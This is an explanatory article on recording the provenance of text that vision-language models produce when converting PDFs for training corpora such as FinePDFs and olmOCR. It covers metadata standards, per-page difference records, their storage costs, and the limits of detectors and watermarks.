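Developers can report how they converted a document only if someone kept a record. For the eel newsletter, a good record would show that the typist wrote "Cathrine" and a model changed it to "Catherine". FinePDFs and olmOCR's output both come with some information about the conversion, but not for individual words.

### A real record from FinePDFs

Each document in FinePDFs has its text and 22 other fields. The preview that Hugging Face provides includes an eight-page US patent for the design of a screen display:

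| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| text | "DISPLAY SCREEN WITH GRAPHICAL USER INTERFACE…" | The converted text |
| id | A long code | Identifier for the document |
| dump | CC-MAIN-2019-18 | Common Crawl snapshot |
| url, date | A Google patent server, April 18, 2019 | Where and when Common Crawl found the PDF |
| file_path, offset | An archive file, position 503,945,311 | Where to find the PDF in the archive |
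| token_count | 2,630 | Length of the text |
| language and four related fields | English, with scores of 0.94 and 0.97 | Results of two ways of detecting the language |
| per_page_languages | English for pages 1–2, unknown for pages 3–8 | Language of each page |
| is_truncated | false | Whether Common Crawl cut the file off |
| extractor | rolmOCR | The converter |
| page_ends | 2671, 6620, 7240, 7860, 8396, 9029, 9649, 10249 | The character at which each page ends |
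| four quality scores | 0.55, 1.25, 1.46, 2.14 | Classifiers' ratings, including one for extraction quality |
| minhash_cluster_size, duplicate_count | 1, 0 | Results of the search for near and exact copies |

The extractor field is the most useful one here. Docling copies text and RolmOCR generates it, so anyone who wants only copied text can keep the documents labeled "docling". Hugging Face released the corpus on September 7, 2025, but didn't fix a misalignment of the Docling and RolmOCR labels until November 11. Anyone who filtered the first version by converter may have kept the wrong documents. The dataset card also calls this field "processor", a name that doesn't appear in the current data.

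The record doesn't show which words RolmOCR changed, or which prompt and settings it used. Pages 3 to 8 of the patent have 536 to 633 characters each, and together they contain about a third of the document's text. These pages are presumably drawings, which make up most of a design patent. RolmOCR may have copied labels from the drawn screen or written text that isn't there.

Missing text is just as hard to interpret. The card's sample record, for a volume from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, has pages ending at characters 8, 10, 20 and 1,361. The two characters between 8 and 10 are line breaks, so page 2 has no text. The original page may be blank, or Hugging Face may have deleted a header or an invented passage from the converted text.

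If Common Crawl stored the whole PDF, a reader can use the archive path and offset to fetch it and check the converted text against it. For truncated files, Hugging Face fetched a new copy from the web and converted that. The record doesn't include a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does) of the new copy, so if the website has since replaced the PDF, a reader could compare the text with the wrong document and not notice.

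### What olmOCR records

olmOCR writes its results in a format that Ai2 developed for an earlier corpus of three trillion tokens, which Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe. A sample record in Mintlify's *Viewing Results*, a guide to olmOCR's output, contains the path of the source file, the olmOCR version (0.2.5), the number of pages and the number of fallback pages, which a parser copied after the model failed. It also has a list of character ranges. The entry [0, 1234, 1] means that the first 1,234 characters come from page 1.

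Recording the version number is an advantage over FinePDFs. Ai2 fixed a problem with invented text on blank pages in version 0.3.0, so it could use these records to find every document converted with an earlier version and convert those documents again.

The record counts the fallback pages but doesn't list them, so in a 12-page document with one fallback page, nobody can tell which page the parser copied. It also doesn't name the model. In one of Ai2's example commands, the user specifies a model on a remote server, so two runs of the same version can use different models. To learn about the teacher model, a reader has to find the card for the training data, *olmOCR-mix-1025*, which names GPT-4.1 and mentions a prompting strategy meant to preserve the text of digitally made pages.

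The page list in the Dolma format labels ranges of characters, and the same kind of label could also mark text that a model changed. In the newsletter, the label [10, 19, "replaced"] would point to "Catherine".

### General standards

The datasheet is one of several standards that cover datasets of all kinds. In it, a dataset's creators answer standard questions about how they collected and processed the data. Soldaini and colleagues include one for Dolma as an appendix and use it to explain their filtering rules. A datasheet can describe a converter in as much detail as its writers like, but it covers the whole corpus and can't mark individual pages.

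The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a more general model, *PROV-DM*, which defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people" involved in producing something. Software can take the place of a person. For the newsletter, the PDF and the converted text are entities, the conversion is an activity, and the VLM is the agent. A program can link the text to the PDF with the relation `wasDerivedFrom`. This relation would apply equally to a perfect copy and a loose paraphrase, so it identifies the source without showing how much of it remains.

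Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, builds on this model. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind it, reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata. Its *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines version 1.1, which lets creators attach provenance to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One example in the specification attributes a column of image labels to a program called "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2". A corpus builder could attribute each document's text to its converter in the same way.

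Croissant also has an extension for responsible AI (RAI). MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) includes free-text fields for preprocessing and "data manipulation", but none for synthetic data. NeurIPS, a major AI conference, now requires RAI metadata with every dataset submission to its Evaluations and Datasets Track, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (2026). The NeurIPS guidelines list a yes-or-no field for synthetic data, `rai:hasSyntheticData`.

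Because the 2024 vocabulary lacks this field, the software described in MIT's *RAI Metadata* writes it under another name, `cb:hasSyntheticData`. A program that searches only for the name the conference uses would miss it. An older release of the software also treated the answer "false" as true if the user had typed it in quotation marks.

A yes-or-no answer about whether a corpus contains synthetic data isn't very informative about converted text, because a corpus with a single model-written chart description and a corpus of synthetic textbooks would both get a yes. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* warns that the answer has limited use unless creators also name the generator and its version and explain how they validated its output. The conference's field for processing steps suits a converter better, since creators are supposed to describe any "synthetic agents" used in those steps.

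The Data & Trust Alliance's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* (2023) proposes a separate standard for businesses, with eight items that include source, legal rights and lineage. Another item is the "generation method", and CMSWire's *Nothing Is Standard About Standards* gives data mining, machine-generated data and sensors as examples. The newsletter's record would need to list two methods, because a person wrote it and a machine transcribed it. The standards body OASIS has taken over this work and released a draft of version 1.0 for public comment in May 2026 (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

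A draft guide from TDWG, a group that sets standards for biodiversity data, has a stricter but narrower rule. Every real record that has been altered to serve as an example must be marked, so that nobody mistakes it for a real observation.

### How often people fill in the fields

MLCommons reports 700,000 datasets with Croissant files, but most of those files may contain nothing about processing. Sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate them automatically and, according to NeurIPS, fill in only the core fields. An audit should be easy, because a program could download the files and count how many name a converter or any other processing step.

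### A minimal record for one page

Suppose a VLM converted the newsletter and produced the text in the first section, with "Catherine", "plenty" and a sentence about the chart. This record would be enough to separate the model's words from the typist's:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source | Hash of the PDF and the location of a stored copy |
| Page | Page 1, characters 0–200 of the text |
| Converter | Software version, exact model and temperature |
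| Prompt | "Transcribe the text and describe any figures." |
| Teacher model | GPT-4.1 |
| Method | Written by a model (alternatives: copied by a parser, blank, failed) |
| Later steps | None (alternatives: a named refiner or filter) |
| Compared with | The PDF's embedded text |
| Differences | 10–19: replaced "Cathrine"; 29–122: figure description; 164–170: replaced "plentie" |

To fill in the last row, a program aligns the output with the embedded text, much as in a WER calculation, and stores only the differences. The rest of the text, here 18 of the 40 words, is copied. The record also keeps the words that the model replaced, so a reader can restore the original spelling without the PDF.

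The chart's description contains "40", "1900" and "1920", which also appear on the axes, so the alignment program might count them as copied even though the model wrote the sentence. It would be safer for the converter to mark descriptions as it writes them, as olmOCR 2 does by putting them inside image links.

If a scan has no text layer, the program has nothing to compare, so the list of differences would have to stay empty. Only the method field would then show that a model wrote the converted text. No record of the conversion can show whether the newsletter's author used a model to write the original.

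### What the records would cost to store

The converter, prompt and teacher model are the same for millions of pages, so a builder can store them once and give each page a short reference number. For a corpus the size of FinePDFs, the rest comes to roughly this:

- **Documents:** 475 million × 36 bytes for a hash and a reference ≈ 17 GB
- **Pages:** 6.3 billion × 5 bytes for the method and a reference ≈ 31 GB
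- **Differences:** 2.2 billion × 20 bytes ≈ 44 GB

The total is about 92 GB, or 2.5% of the corpus's 3.65 terabytes. The page count assumes 13.2 pages per document, as in the earlier estimate for RolmOCR. The number of differences assumes that a quarter of the words came from RolmOCR and that it got 0.4% of them wrong, which is olmOCR-2's error rate on ordinary English pages in FaithC4. With ten times as many differences, the total would be close to 490 GB, or 13% of the corpus.

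Producing the list of differences would take the most work, because it requires running a parser on every PDF that the VLM converted. RolmOCR converted about 4.2 billion pages of FinePDFs. If each processor core parsed ten pages a second, 1,000 cores would need about five days.

### Comparing the output with the embedded text

If nobody made a record during conversion, a researcher who has the PDF can run this comparison later. Reading order is the main difficulty. In the first olmOCR paper, Poznanski and colleagues describe pypdf's extracted text as "highly noisy", with headers and other clutter mixed into the main content. Aligning such text word by word with a well-ordered transcription would produce many false differences.

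A cruder check ignores order and lists every word in the output that appears nowhere in the page's embedded text. On the newsletter, it would flag 11 of the 40 words, including "Catherine", "plenty" and the estimated "10". It would miss the other 11 words of the chart description because they also occur on the page. Running the check in reverse finds words the converter dropped, such as "Cathrine" and "plentie".

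This check can't find a wrong word that appears elsewhere on the page. If a report mentions both 1912 and 1921, a converter could swap the years and neither would be flagged. On scans with a hidden OCR layer, the check would also flag many words that the VLM read correctly and the older software didn't.

### Running two converters

For scans, a researcher can convert the page again with another tool and look for differences between the two versions. Ai2 says olmOCR costs about $190 per million pages, so converting even a large sample is cheap. At that rate, converting all 4.2 billion RolmOCR pages again would cost about $800,000.

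The share of the first converter's errors that this catches is

1 − P(second tool makes the same error | first tool made it)

If both tools independently change "Cathrine" to "Catherine" 10% of the time, comparing their outputs catches 90% of the first tool's changes. If the second tool repeats four out of five of those changes, the comparison catches only 20%. olmOCR would therefore be a poor check on RolmOCR, since both were trained on the same GPT-4o transcriptions.

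A traditional engine is a better partner for a VLM. In FaithC4, docTR and Tesseract restored none of the scrambled words, so they are unlikely to repeat a silent correction. But they make more errors of their own on bad scans. The best traditional engine on the Uruguayan archive had a median CER of 5.7%. If those errors were spread evenly, about a quarter of five-letter words would contain one:

1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 25%

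Somebody would have to look at the page for each disagreement, or at least for those involving names and numbers.

### Detectors and watermarks

AI-text detectors need only the text, not a provenance record, but they have little to detect on a page that a model mostly copied. Many of them rely on a model's writing being more predictable to a language model than a person's writing is, and a mostly copied page contains little that the model wrote itself.

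Suppose a detector averages the log-probability of a text's tokens, which is typically one unit higher for model-written text and varies by about three units from token to token. If a converter changed two tokens on a page of 600, the average would rise by at most about

2 / 600 ≈ 0.003

The average of 600 tokens already varies by about 3/√600 ≈ 0.12 from page to page, nearly 40 times as much. A more sensitive detector wouldn't solve this, because "Catherine" is a normal word for a person to write.

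Detectors should do better on entirely invented pages. For a 200-token essay like the one RolmOCR wrote, the same calculation gives a difference of 1 against a typical variation of 0.21. But the detector would have to score each page separately, because one invented page has little effect on the average of a long document. Even then, it would wrongly flag some human prose, and real pages vastly outnumber invented ones.

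A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds as it writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favors one half. A detector counts how many of the *n* tokens, *g*, come from the favored half:

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Scores far above zero are unlikely by chance. If 75% of the tokens come from the favored half, a 200-token essay scores 7.1, which is overwhelming evidence, but a 20-token chart description scores only 2.2, which about one human text in 70 would reach by chance.

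Transcription leaves almost no room for a watermark, because the page determines nearly every word. A converter could strengthen the watermark only by departing from the page's wording, which it should avoid. The developer also has to build the watermark in, and a refining model that later rewords the text can weaken or erase it.

### Reducing the need for records

The simplest way to avoid model-written text is to copy a document's existing text wherever possible. A dataset builder who uses a parser for every PDF with good embedded text needs only one label for those documents. But parsers usually have trouble with tables and equations, and Hugging Face warns that its Docling text can also have broken words and paragraphs in the wrong order.

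A combined method could avoid some of this. The VLM would supply the reading order and table structure, and a program would then replace the VLM's words with their closest matches in the embedded text. "Catherine" would go back to "Cathrine" and "plenty" to "plentie". This would be risky on scans with a bad OCR layer, so the builder would first have to check the quality of the embedded text.

Keeping the original matters more for scans, because a model or OCR engine has to read the page. The builders of FinePDFs can rely on Common Crawl to store most of its PDFs. For files from anywhere else, a dataset's builder has to keep a copy or trust that the owner will.

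A builder who keeps the originals and a version number for each page can reconvert only the affected pages when a better tool appears. At Ai2's price, replacing 100 million pages from a faulty version would cost about $19,000. The new text also needs a new record, because adding or removing even one letter shifts the position of every character after it.
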